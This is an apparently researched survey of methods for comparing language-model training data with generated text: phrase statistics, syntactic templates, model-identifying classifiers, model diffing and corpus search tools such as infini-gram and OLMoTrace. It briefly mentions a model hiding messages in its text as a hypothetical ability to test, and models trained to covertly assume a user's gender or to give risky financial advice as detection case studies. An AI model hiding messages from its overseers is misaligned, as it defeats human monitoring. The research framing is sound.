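# Comparing training data with generated text to discover behaviours in language models

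## Four ways generated text can relate to training data

A large language model is a program that learns statistical regularities from a very large body of text and then generates text in response to requests. Its training corpus is all the text it learned from, at any stage of training. Researchers compare this corpus with the generated text to find out what a model does and where its behaviours come from. Some recurring patterns in the output have an obvious counterpart in the corpus, some look like altered versions of something there, and some have no apparent source. Other patterns are common in the corpus but never appear in the output. The comparison is useful because nobody writes these behaviours into a model by hand. They form during training, and the people who trained the model often learn of them by reading its output.

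### What a model trains on

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. Because the draw is usually random, one prompt can lead to many different texts, so a claim about what a model does needs more than one sample to support it.

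Developers train a model in stages, and the phrase "training data" means something different at each of them.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token more probable. Most of the text for open models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Developers add books and Wikipedia, and filter out duplicates and toxic pages. After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, in which a model instructed to translate "The small dog" into French responded with "The small dog crossed the road."

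Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by training the model on pairs of instructions and responses, often tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it is trained to predict only the response, with the instruction as context. So a phrase that appears only in the instructions is in the training data, but this stage never trains the model to produce it.

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The older method trains a separate reward model on human judgements, then uses it to steer the language model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Both methods make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. Half of the answers in such a corpus are therefore examples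 of what the model should not write. The preferred answers are not always good either, since each only has to be better than the one it is paired with. In one pair from a public dataset, which Jurafsky and Martin adapt, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the preferred answer states that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the furthest from the everyday idea of learning from a text, because the model learns from text it wrote itself. The dataset supplies problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics. The model writes solutions, a fixed rule marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into one family of models, splits the computation into a generator, which has the model write answers,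 and a trainer, which updates the model on them. Someone who searches the published dataset will find the problems but not the answers the model was trained on.

Post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, but similar data can also appear earlier in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose base version trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on another 100 billion selected tokens in a stage called midtraining. The midtraining data included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Searching only the fine-tuning data for the origin of an instruction-following habit could therefore miss it. Some of the training data is also itself generated text. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the Olmo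 3 developers generated synthetic data for both fine-tuning and preference training.

Olmo 3 is unusual because its developers released the data for every stage of training. Outsiders do not know the details of how closed commercial models were trained, and the developers of many models with public weights also withhold the training data. Studies of this kind therefore often use the same few fully open models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, included the OLMo and Apertus families because their training data is public and their developers had released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Researchers can compare these copies to see between which two stages a pattern appears.

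### Measuring performance and describing behaviour

Most research on language models measures how well they do at some task. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (July 2023), Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, then at the University of Washington, argue that this leaves out the prior question of what the models do. They observe that the field has a growing number of performance tests but no comparable vocabulary for describing what models do when they pass or fail them. They propose to build that vocabulary, and suggest comparing training data with generated data as one way to find its categories. Their June 2025 version in the *Journal of Social Computing* keeps the argument, definitions and examples almost unchanged.

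The argument begins with an imaginary system, the "Newformer", which has a completely new architecture and beats every existing model on most tests. The composition of its training data is public, but no laboratory can afford to train it again, and smaller versions lack the interesting abilities. Many of today's methods for looking inside a network would be useless because they depend on parts the Newformer does not have. Researchers could still prompt it, read its output, and relate that output to the training data. A similar situation arose when Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, displaced the earlier recurrent networks. The field moved on without an explanatory theory of how the older systems had worked, and tools built to study their inner workings did not carry over.

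A vocabulary of behaviours needs a definition of behaviour, and the one that Holtzman and colleagues offer is short. Write the model as a function *M* that takes an input from a set *X* and a source of randomness *R* and returns an output in *Y*:

*M*: *X* × *R* → *Y*

A behaviour is then a function *B* from the same inputs to a set of features *F*:

*B*: *X* → *F*

For a language model, *B* might take a prompt and predict, yes or no, whether the model's reply will get stuck repeating the same words. For an image generator, *B* might take a caption and return the probability that the picture contains at least one dog.

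Under this definition, a behaviour is a regularity in a model's output that one can predict from the input. *B* is given the input but not the random draw, so it has to capture a tendency rather than the accident of one sample. It predicts only a feature of the output. A behaviour is therefore a small predictive model of a larger model, and it can be right or wrong. "The model repeats itself" does not meet the definition until someone adds after which prompts, or how often. Holtzman and colleagues also give an information-theoretic measure of how much a behaviour reveals about the output.

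Holtzman and colleagues grant that benchmarks, the standardised sets of tasks on which researchers score models, can hint at a model's behaviours. If a model does well on one task and badly on another that everyone thought similar, it makes sense to investigate the difference. But the gap in scores does not show what the model did differently. A summary of a news story, for instance, has to repeat names that may be new to the model, so a good summariser must be able to copy from its input. Successful copying raises the score, but nobody could tell from the score that copying was the reason. Scores can also reward the wrong thing. Researchers found that systems could solve SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while looking at only one of the two sentences, and that image-captioning systems gained credit on standard metrics for mentioning objects absent from the picture.

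Their best example comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A user could get a summary from it by typing "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after an article. Scores alone would not have suggested trying this. People noticed it in the model's output and tested it afterwards. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues appended the string to news articles, kept the first three sentences that GPT-2 wrote next, and measured their overlap with reference summaries. The average score was 21.4, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, so by this measure GPT-2 could barely summarise. But without the string, its score dropped to 15.0. This 6.4-point drop is evidence of a dependable behaviour, even though the model was bad at the task.

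The argument is right about scores but less obviously right about benchmarks. A scoring rule fixes in advance what is counted, so a score cannot reveal a pattern that nobody thought of. But a benchmark also produces thousands of model answers, and a researcher who reads them may well find something new. Holtzman and colleagues could reply that the researcher then made the discovery by reading, which seems fair. They still consider benchmarks the best way to compare models across laboratories, and they expect newly found behaviours to suggest new tests. If researchers found that a model could hide messages in its text, they would want to test that ability in poems, computer code and every other task already on the list.

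### The four relations

If behaviours are regularities in generated text, we can ask how each regularity relates to the training data. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish four possibilities.

| Relation | In the training data | In the generated text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | A pattern | The same pattern | A summary after "TL;DR" |
| Idiosyncratic | No apparent direct cause | A pattern | Translations of zero length |
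| Contingent | A pattern | A different pattern that results from it | The alleged hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2 |
| Unexpressed | A pattern | Nothing corresponding | Consistency over a long story |

Behaviour that appears in both the training data and the generated text is the easiest to look for. A researcher can start with an odd habit in the output or a convention in the training data, then check whether it also appears in the other. For example, people on the web put "TL;DR" next to short summaries of long posts, and GPT-2 did the same.

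Searching the training data for an idiosyncratic behaviour finds nothing. For example, many large translation models tend to assign high probability to an empty translation, which Holtzman and colleagues count among the behaviours that do not appear to be caused directly by the training data. This probably happens because of how models score whole sequences.

Holtzman and colleagues think contingent behaviour is perhaps the hardest to find. One pattern in the training data produces a different pattern in the output, so searching the data for the output pattern finds nothing useful, and someone reading the data cannot guess what its patterns will turn into. Their example is DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. In 2022 Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis reported that certain nonsense words seemed to produce certain kinds of picture fairly consistently, as if the system had a private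 vocabulary. Others disputed this, and Holtzman and colleagues describe it only as a hypothesis.

Unexpressed behaviour, by contrast, appears in the training data but not in the model's output. For example, human authors keep characters and events consistent throughout a novel, but Holtzman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models did not yet do this in very long documents. A better model could make this example obsolete without changing the category.

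Calling a behaviour shared or unexpressed requires knowing what is present in the training data and the generated text, while calling it idiosyncratic or contingent requires knowing something about its causes, which is much harder. A pattern may appear in both the corpus and the output without one having produced the other. The difference between idiosyncratic and contingent may also depend on whether anyone has yet thought of the right thing to look for in the corpus. The four relations also leave out quantity. For example, Holtzman and colleagues would ask whether the Newformer, too, repeats phrases more often than its training data does. Repetition counts as shared because it occurs in both, but that label leaves out the excess, which is the interesting part.

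How a behaviour is classified therefore depends on the prompts and features used in the search. Someone who gave GPT-2 news articles without adding "TL;DR:" would have had good reason to list summarization as unexpressed. The exact sentence GPT-2 wrote about a new article was very likely nowhere in its training data, so a search for that wording would suggest that the behaviour had no source there. A search for the looser pattern, a long text followed by "TL;DR:" and a short restatement, gives the opposite result.

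Another result on GPT-2 shows how much the conclusion depends on which part of the corpus is searched. Radford and colleagues had removed non-English web pages from the training data, so they were surprised that the model could translate some French into English. It did so poorly, scoring 11.5 on the usual measure, against 33.5 for the best system at the time that had learned without translated examples. Based on the description of the dataset alone, this ability would have been called idiosyncratic. But when they ran a language detector over the 40 gigabytes of text, they found about 10 megabytes of French. They also found English pages that quoted a French phrase and translated it, such as one explaining the patent notice "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement". The filter had missed these passages because it worked on whole pages. Finding them doesn't prove that they taught GPT-2 to translate,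 but it does show that the training data contained a possible source for the ability.

Searching more text than the model trained on can also mislead. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released both the training mix and the larger pool that they drew it from, which has 9 trillion tokens for pretraining. A match in the pool may come from a document that the model never trained on.

These dependencies suggest an order of work. A researcher first collects generated text and looks for recurring patterns, then searches the corpus for them and compares the frequencies of those that appear in both. If patterns remain unexplained, the next step is to look more closely at possible indirect sources, especially the post-training data, which is smaller and more directly aimed at shaping the model's answers. Estimating which individual examples changed an output is worthwhile only after that, because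 it takes a lot of computation and requires a specific question. It is best to decide last whether the pattern should have its own name.

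## Finding patterns that recur in generated text

A phrase that recurs in a model's answers may reflect a tendency of the model, or it may come from the prompts or the token sampling method. It may also seem overused only because the researcher compared the answers with the wrong kind of human text. A researcher can rule out most of these alternatives, but only by planning the sample before counting anything.

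### Collecting the sample

Every finding about generated text holds for some population of prompts, and the prompts themselves can create patterns. A set full of requests for fairy tales, for example, will produce "once upon a time" far more often than any general collection of human text. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of stories by 19 models, human reviewers read the 80 leading candidates for an overused story opening and confirmed 94% of them. The rest were genre conventions, including "once upon a time".

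A pattern can also go unnoticed when few prompts bring it out. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two detection methods on a model trained to assume, without mentioning it, that the user is a woman. The model answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Few of these prompts gave the assumption a chance to show, no answer stated it, and both methods missed it.

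Even a hundred answers to one prompt are weak evidence of how a model answers other prompts. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers by running 20 prompts 50 times each. If two of the prompts provoke a phrase every time, the phrase appears in 10% of the sample. Collecting one answer to each of 1,000 different prompts avoids this. It also helps to decide in advance which features to compare. A participant in the research for *Beyond One Output* (2026) described asking a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but every story was about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and the participant wondered whether that made the stories similar. The answer depends on whether the researcher is comparing names or plots.

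Decoding is the method of picking each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same text. Sampling, the usual method, draws tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours likely ones. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B, an early fully open model, write text from only a start-of-document marker. They measured repetition by how much a compression program could shrink the output's sequence of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The sequence shrank by a factor of 703 under greedy decoding and about 6 under ordinary sampling. The factor of 703 almost certainly comes from copies of a single text, so it is not evidence about the model's style. When the same model summarised film reviews, each prompt was different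 and decoding made little difference. Between 95.8% and 97.8% of the summaries contained a common sequence of six parts of speech, whatever the decoding setting.

Differences in length can also produce a gap, since a longer text has more chances to contain a common sequence. In the film-review test, the human summaries averaged 25 words and OLMo-7B's averaged 194. At least one of the common sequences appeared in 46.4% of the human summaries and 97.0% of the model's. But the rates per word were 0.040 and 0.041, so nearly the whole gap for this model came from length.

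The training stage of the sampled model matters because some habits appear only after post-training. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) presents collections of model text built to match existing reference collections of human English and Czech. In the English part, the string "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words, while it never occurs in the human reference corpus. It comes mainly from instruction-tuned models and is rare or absent in base models, which have only had pretraining. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for single words: almost all of the words that researchers had listed as overused appear more often in the output of Llama Instruct than in that of Llama Base. A sample from the base model would therefore miss these habits. Comparing samples from both versions is also difficult, because researchers often give the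 base model passages to continue and the post-trained version requests, so any difference between the outputs could come from the prompts.

A human baseline should match the model's text in topic and genre. Medical evidence reviews written by people are formulaic, and 83.3% of the reviews that Shaib and colleagues used as references contained a common six-part sequence. Someone who compared model-written medical reviews with human film summaries would find the model's text much more formulaic, but the difference would come from the genre. The date of the text matters too. *Antislop* (2025), which describes a system for removing overused phrases, takes its human phrase rates from creative writing on Reddit and from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. That baseline is sensible for stories, but it would make a model that writes business emails appear to overuse words like "deadline"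 and "stakeholder".

### Testing words and phrases

Suppose a phrase appears in 70 of 1,000 model answers and in 20 of 1,000 human ones. The standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the difference that chance alone would typically produce:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answers, and *p* is the rate in the two samples combined, 90 out of 2,000 or 0.045. The difference is 0.05 and the denominator is about 0.0093, so *z* is about 5.4.

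A *z* above 1.96 would meet the usual 5% standard for a single phrase chosen in advance, but a program that compares 10,000 phrases at that standard will flag about 500 of them even if the model writes exactly as people do. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of phrases, which raises the threshold to about 4.6. The phrase with 70 against 20 still passes, but a phrase with 45 against 20 has a *z* of about 3.2 and fails. That phrase would look convincing on its own, since chance produces a gap that large only about 16 times in 10,000. Among 10,000 candidates, though, we should expect about 16 such phrases by chance.

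The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of making even one false claim, which is strict for a first search. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false claims among those accepted. It ranks the phrases from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large. It then finds the last phrase whose *p*-value is no more than 0.05 times its rank divided by 10,000, and accepts that phrase and every phrase before it. The phrase with 45 against 20 could pass, but only if about 325 phrases had a *p*-value as small as its own.

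The number of candidates has to include everything the search could have flagged. A researcher who reads the answers, notices a phrase and tests it on the same answers has in effect tested every phrase they might have noticed. Testing the phrase on a fresh sample solves this. *z* also grows with the sample size, so a large *z* does not necessarily mean a large difference. For example, counts of 450 and 200 in samples of 10,000 give a *z* of about 10, although the model uses the phrase only 2.25 times as often as people do.

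The test counts answers that contain the phrase, because counting every occurrence would skew the result when occurrences cluster within a text. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, one of the most frequent Czech sequences is the word for "against" four times in a row, and it comes from a single text in which Gemini 1.5 Pro broke down and repeated itself. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts "despite these challenges" 16 times and "I began to" more than fifty times in one book. These counts from one book show little about how often the model would use the phrases in another.

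*Antislop* ranks words and phrases by their frequency in the model's text divided by their frequency in human text. Some patterns in the output of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, are up to 85,000 times as frequent as in human writing. A ratio that large depends mostly on how rare the pattern is in the baseline, and it is undefined if a phrase such as "a testament to the" never appears in the human corpus. The ratio is useful for finding candidates, but the test above is better for deciding which to believe. *Antislop* also counts sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" and finds them 6.3 times as often in some models' output as in human text. A search for fixed phrases would miss this pattern because X and Y change each time.

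### Repeated sentence patterns

Shaib and colleagues look for patterns of this looser kind without deciding beforehand what they are. Their program replaces every token with its part of speech and searches for sequences of labels that recur. Formally, take a text as a sequence of tokens *T* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) and a function *f* that assigns each token a more abstract label. A syntactic template is then any run of labels in *f*(*T*) that occurs at least *τ* times. They give two phrases, from a film review and a news summary, that share a template of seven labels:

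| Determiner | Adjective | Noun | Preposition | Determiner | Adjective | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | romantic | comedy | about | a | corporate | executive |
| a | humorous | insight | into | the | perceived | class |

The only word the two phrases have in common is "a", so a phrase count would find nothing.

They used templates of four to eight labels and kept the 100 most frequent in each collection of text. They sampled OLMo-7B and eight other models, all from 2024 or earlier, on summaries of film reviews, news stories and medical evidence. In the news summaries, all nine models used more templates per word than the human authors, usually about twice as many. The models also used more in the film reviews, from barely above the human rate to nearly four times it. But in the medical reviews, seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than people did. The common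 impression that models write to a formula therefore holds for some genres but not for medical reviews, where people also write to a formula.

They then tested whether the templates came from pretraining. They could do this for OLMo-7B because its pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. They took a random 10 billion tokens of it, labelled every token, and listed the 50,000 most frequent sequences of six labels. That list contained 75% of the templates in the model's output and 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The abstract gives slightly different figures, 76% and 35%, and describes the second as a share of human-authored text. That is a different comparison, and the body of the paper, which explains the procedure, supports the one with random sequences.

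Templates are frequent sequences, and sequences that are frequent in one body of English are likely to be frequent in another. One would therefore expect more templates than random sequences to appear among Dolma's 50,000 most common sequences, even if the model had learned nothing peculiar from Dolma. Templates from human summaries of the same films would be a fairer comparison. A template missing from the list may also still occur in Dolma, but less often. The result does show that most of these patterns are ordinary grammar that the model could have picked up in pretraining. The first saved copy of OLMo-7B supports this, because after 4 billion tokens of training it was already much better at predicting text that fits the templates than other text.

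Later work uses the same method with different measures. *Domain Regeneration* (2025) compares the full distributions of several measures of sentence complexity in human text and in text that models produced for the same domain. The models' sentences varied less and had fewer extreme values, while their averages were often higher than the human ones. Comparing averages alone would have missed the loss of variety. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses templates, but defines "template rate" as the share of a text's tokens that fall inside a common template. Shaib and colleagues use the same term for the share of texts that contain at least one template, so their figures are not comparable.

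### Classifiers that tell models apart

Phrase counts and templates only find the kinds of pattern they were designed to count. A classifier can show that two sets of text differ before anyone knows how they differ. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to several models and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model to identify which model had written an answer, and tested it on the rest. For five chat models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

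To find out where the differences lay, they removed information from the answers and trained a new classifier on what was left.

| Text the classifier saw | Accuracy, five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with all other text masked | 73.1% |
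| Paraphrases of the answers | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice evidently carries much of the signal, since scrambling the word order lowers accuracy so little. But a classifier can also tell the models apart after another model, GPT-4o mini, has paraphrased their answers. Sun and colleagues infer that the models differ in meaning as well as wording. That is plausible, though a paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points, the level of detail and roughly the length, and a classifier could use any of these. They also trained a separate classifier on the paraphrases, so the 91.4% accuracy does not show that a classifier trained on the original answers would recognise a paraphrased one.

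A classifier can score highly at telling models apart just because one model writes longer answers or uses more bullet points. Sun and colleagues checked this with four smaller models by asking for plain text, and separately for one paragraph of at most 100 words. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% and 93.0% respectively, so length and formatting explain only a little of it. They also tried to distinguish answers that one model had written under different decoding methods, and the best accuracy for any pair was 59.6%, where chance is 50%. The same checks would matter even more for a classifier that separates model text from human text, because leftover web formatting or a different mix of topics could be enough to tell the two apart.

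The classifier doesn't show what distinguishes one model's text from another's. To find out, Sun and colleagues trained a much simpler model on counts of single words and word pairs. It still reached 85.5% accuracy, and the weight it gave to each phrase shows which ones distinguish the models. "Certainly", "such as" and "overall" were characteristic of GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" were characteristic of Claude. These phrases are candidates for the kind of test described earlier.

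Two further experiments by Sun and colleagues connect the differences to training data. They fine-tuned two base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the two models' answers fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also fine-tuned copies of one base model on answers from two other models, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. So a model can pick up another model's recognisable style from its answers. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same task to models that have only been pretrained, where fewer design choices could explain a difference, and *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) extends it to systems that handle images as well as text.

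### Descriptions proposed by a model

Another way to identify an unknown difference is to show a language model samples of both texts and ask how they differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) set out the basic task of finding a plain English statement that is true more often of one set of texts than of another. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) added the user's purpose and, optionally, examples of useful answers to the prompt. GPT-3 could process only about 3,200 tokens of this material at once, so the choice of samples mattered a great deal. A language model will nearly always propose a difference, even if the texts do not differ, so the important step is testing the proposal on texts the model has not seen.

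*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing a model before and after a modification. Both versions answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by subject and split into two parts. One model reads 20 pairs of answers from the first part and describes a possible difference between the versions. A second model receives that description and a single answer from the other part, with no label showing which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each side of the description. The description counts as validated if the scores distinguish the two versions and the result remains significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the descriptions.

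They first tested the method on differences they had created themselves, by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. In every run, at least one validated description named the right personality. This is a lenient standard because each run had up to 35 chances, but on average 65% of the subject groups produced a correct description. They then tested real modifications, including a Llama model in which ten facts had been changed by editing its weights directly. Yes-or-no questions about the edited model's personality showed almost no change, but using the method, they found that its longer answers drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania.

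The results again depended on the prompts. For a model that had been made to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions from prompts about personality passed the test. About 10 of the 50 descriptions from prompts that asked the model to complete text about people and other entities did pass, and these described vaguer and less accurate completions. The effect was small. Given one answer from each version, the scores put the two in the right order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can also pass without being entirely true. Pope and colleagues note that their descriptions tend to combine several differences, and one or two accurate claims can be enough for the whole description to pass.

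A different approach starts from a fixed list of features. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass each text through a "reader" model fitted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's internal numbers into many features, few of them active at once. Each feature has a short description, such as "mentions of dogs", so the reader in effect checks every text for tens of thousands of properties. The method calculates the difference in how often each feature appears in two sets of texts, and a language model summarises the largest differences. In a comparison of Grok-4 with nine other models, for example, it found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often, by 20 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues report that the method found bigger differences than language models did alone, at between an eighth and a half of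 the cost.

Kempf and colleagues compared the two approaches again, using an improved version of the one that relies only on language models, and found them about equally good. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Jiang and colleagues scored a description by the difference in how often the property appeared in each model's text. A property that appears in 10% of comparisons and always points to the right model scores 10 points, as does one that appears in every comparison and points to the right model 55% of the time. Because this score doesn't distinguish rare but reliable properties from common but barely informative ones, Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the description of its harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the comparisons.

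People are poor judges of which descriptions will hold up, so an expert's approval of a description is weak evidence until the description has predicted something. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's play changed while it learned the board game Diplomacy. Experts gave high ratings to descriptions that a language model had written from summaries of the games. But when judges used these descriptions to tell excerpts from early in training from later ones, only 3 of 14 helped significantly, compared with 9 of 20 single sparse autoencoder features and 26 of 29 groups of related features. The test put the summary-based descriptions at a disadvantage, since an excerpt of 250 tokens can hardly reveal a plan to betray an ally several turns later.

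The most convincing way to check a described pattern, where the pattern allows it, is to count how often it occurs. Kempf and colleagues used two methods to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One method produced the description that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", and the other showed that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, which are signs of the same habit. A direct search then found table formatting in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

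## Searching the training corpus for what a model wrote

A researcher who finds a recurring phrase in a model's output can search the training corpus for it. Software can now find an exact phrase among trillions of tokens in a fraction of a second. Interpreting the result is harder, because many phrases appear in a large corpus even when the model didn't copy them from it, and a search can miss passages that the model learned from.

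### How to find a phrase among trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus from start to finish for every phrase would take far too long, so search tools sort the corpus once in advance. The usual method is a suffix array. Take a text of six words, "to be or not to be". For each word, write down the text that starts there and runs to the end. These are the suffixes of the text. Then sort them alphabetically:

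| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. The program does not store the suffixes themselves, since it can read them from the text at those positions.

Sorting puts all suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other. To find "to be", the program looks at a row near the middle, such as row 3. "Not to be" comes before "to be" in the alphabet, so the program can ignore rows 1 to 3. It keeps halving the remaining rows until it finds the first and last ones that begin with "to be", which are rows 5 and 6. The phrase therefore occurs twice, at words 5 and 1. Because of this halving, about 40 steps are enough for a trillion tokens.

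A phrase that is not in the text still has a place in the alphabetical order. "To be happy" would go between rows 5 and 6, which both begin with "to be". So a single lookup shows that the whole phrase is absent but its first two words are present. This is useful for tracing long answers.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays for four public corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total. The index takes up seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for a position in the text. Building the index for one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine. The infini-gram tool could then count a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was. Earlier tools stored a table of every n-gram (a run of *n* tokens) with its count, which becomes impractical as *n* grows. For a corpus of this size, a table of five-token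 runs alone would fill 28 terabytes.

Storage is still a serious problem. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text by keeping only part of the suffix array and reconstructing the rest when needed. They indexed 46 terabytes of text this way. The smaller index is slower to search, and a 1,000-byte query can take 25 seconds on their largest corpus. Their index also stores the text as raw bytes instead of tokens, which avoids a problem described below.

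### Tracing a whole answer with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) extends infini-gram from single phrases to whole answers. It highlights the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the largest model it supports, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Nearly all of these tokens come from pretraining, with 34 billion from midtraining and 1.6 billion from post-training.

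The tool begins by finding the maximal matching spans, which are matches that are not part of a longer one. If "built for the 1962" and "built for the 1962 World Fair" both occur in the training data, it keeps only the second. For every token in the answer, it looks up all the text from that token to the end of the answer. That whole string is almost never in the corpus, so the tool checks the neighbouring entries in the sorted order to find the longest beginning of the string that does occur. It can run these lookups in parallel, and it then removes any span that lies inside another. It does not allow a span to start or end in the middle of a word, or to continue past a full stop or line break, so a copied paragraph shows up as several separate sentences.

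Most of these spans are short everyday phrases, so the second step keeps only the long and unusual ones. The tool scores each span by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, which gives low scores to long spans and spans with rare words. It keeps the lowest-scoring spans, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also tried keeping the longest spans, but those spans retrieved less relevant documents. Because the score treats tokens as independent, it makes a set phrase such as "the United States of America" look much rarer than it is.

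In the third step, the tool retrieves up to ten document excerpts for each span, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and excerpts from the same document into one entry. Finally, it ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search score based on shared words, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query. In a test on 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per answer.

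To check the ranking, an expert rated the top five documents that an early version of the tool found for each conversation, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o rated the same version slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues then used GPT-4o's ratings to adjust the settings. The final version's scores, 1.82 and 1.50, come only from GPT-4o. They are probably slightly too high, because the settings were chosen to raise them.

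The ratings also measure whether a document is about the right topic, not whether the model learned from it. A web page about Seattle's Space Needle could get a 3 even if the model learned what it wrote about the tower elsewhere. The model could also have learned a turn of phrase from a page on an unrelated topic, which would get a 0.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the answer, or as evidence or a citation for it. They also defend word-for-word matching as a heuristic, arguing that documents with matching text are likely to have influenced the answer. The two positions are compatible, but testing the heuristic would require estimating influence, which takes far more computation.

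The paper's examples show why the warning is needed. In a Tolkien-style story, the model wrote "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the line in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Many other pages probably contain the line too. In another example, the model calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found the same line of working in the post-training data. But any model that could do the calculation would get 210, so the model might have written this line without having seen it.

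### How much models copy

OLMoTrace is designed for inspecting one answer at a time. To measure copying across many texts, researchers use n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the corpus. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) gives an example with letters in place of tokens. Suppose the corpus contains only "hello" and "world", and the model writes "lloyd". One of its five letters is new, as are two of its four pairs, two of its three triples and both of its four-letter runs. Novelty never falls as *n* increases, because any run that contains a new run is itself new.

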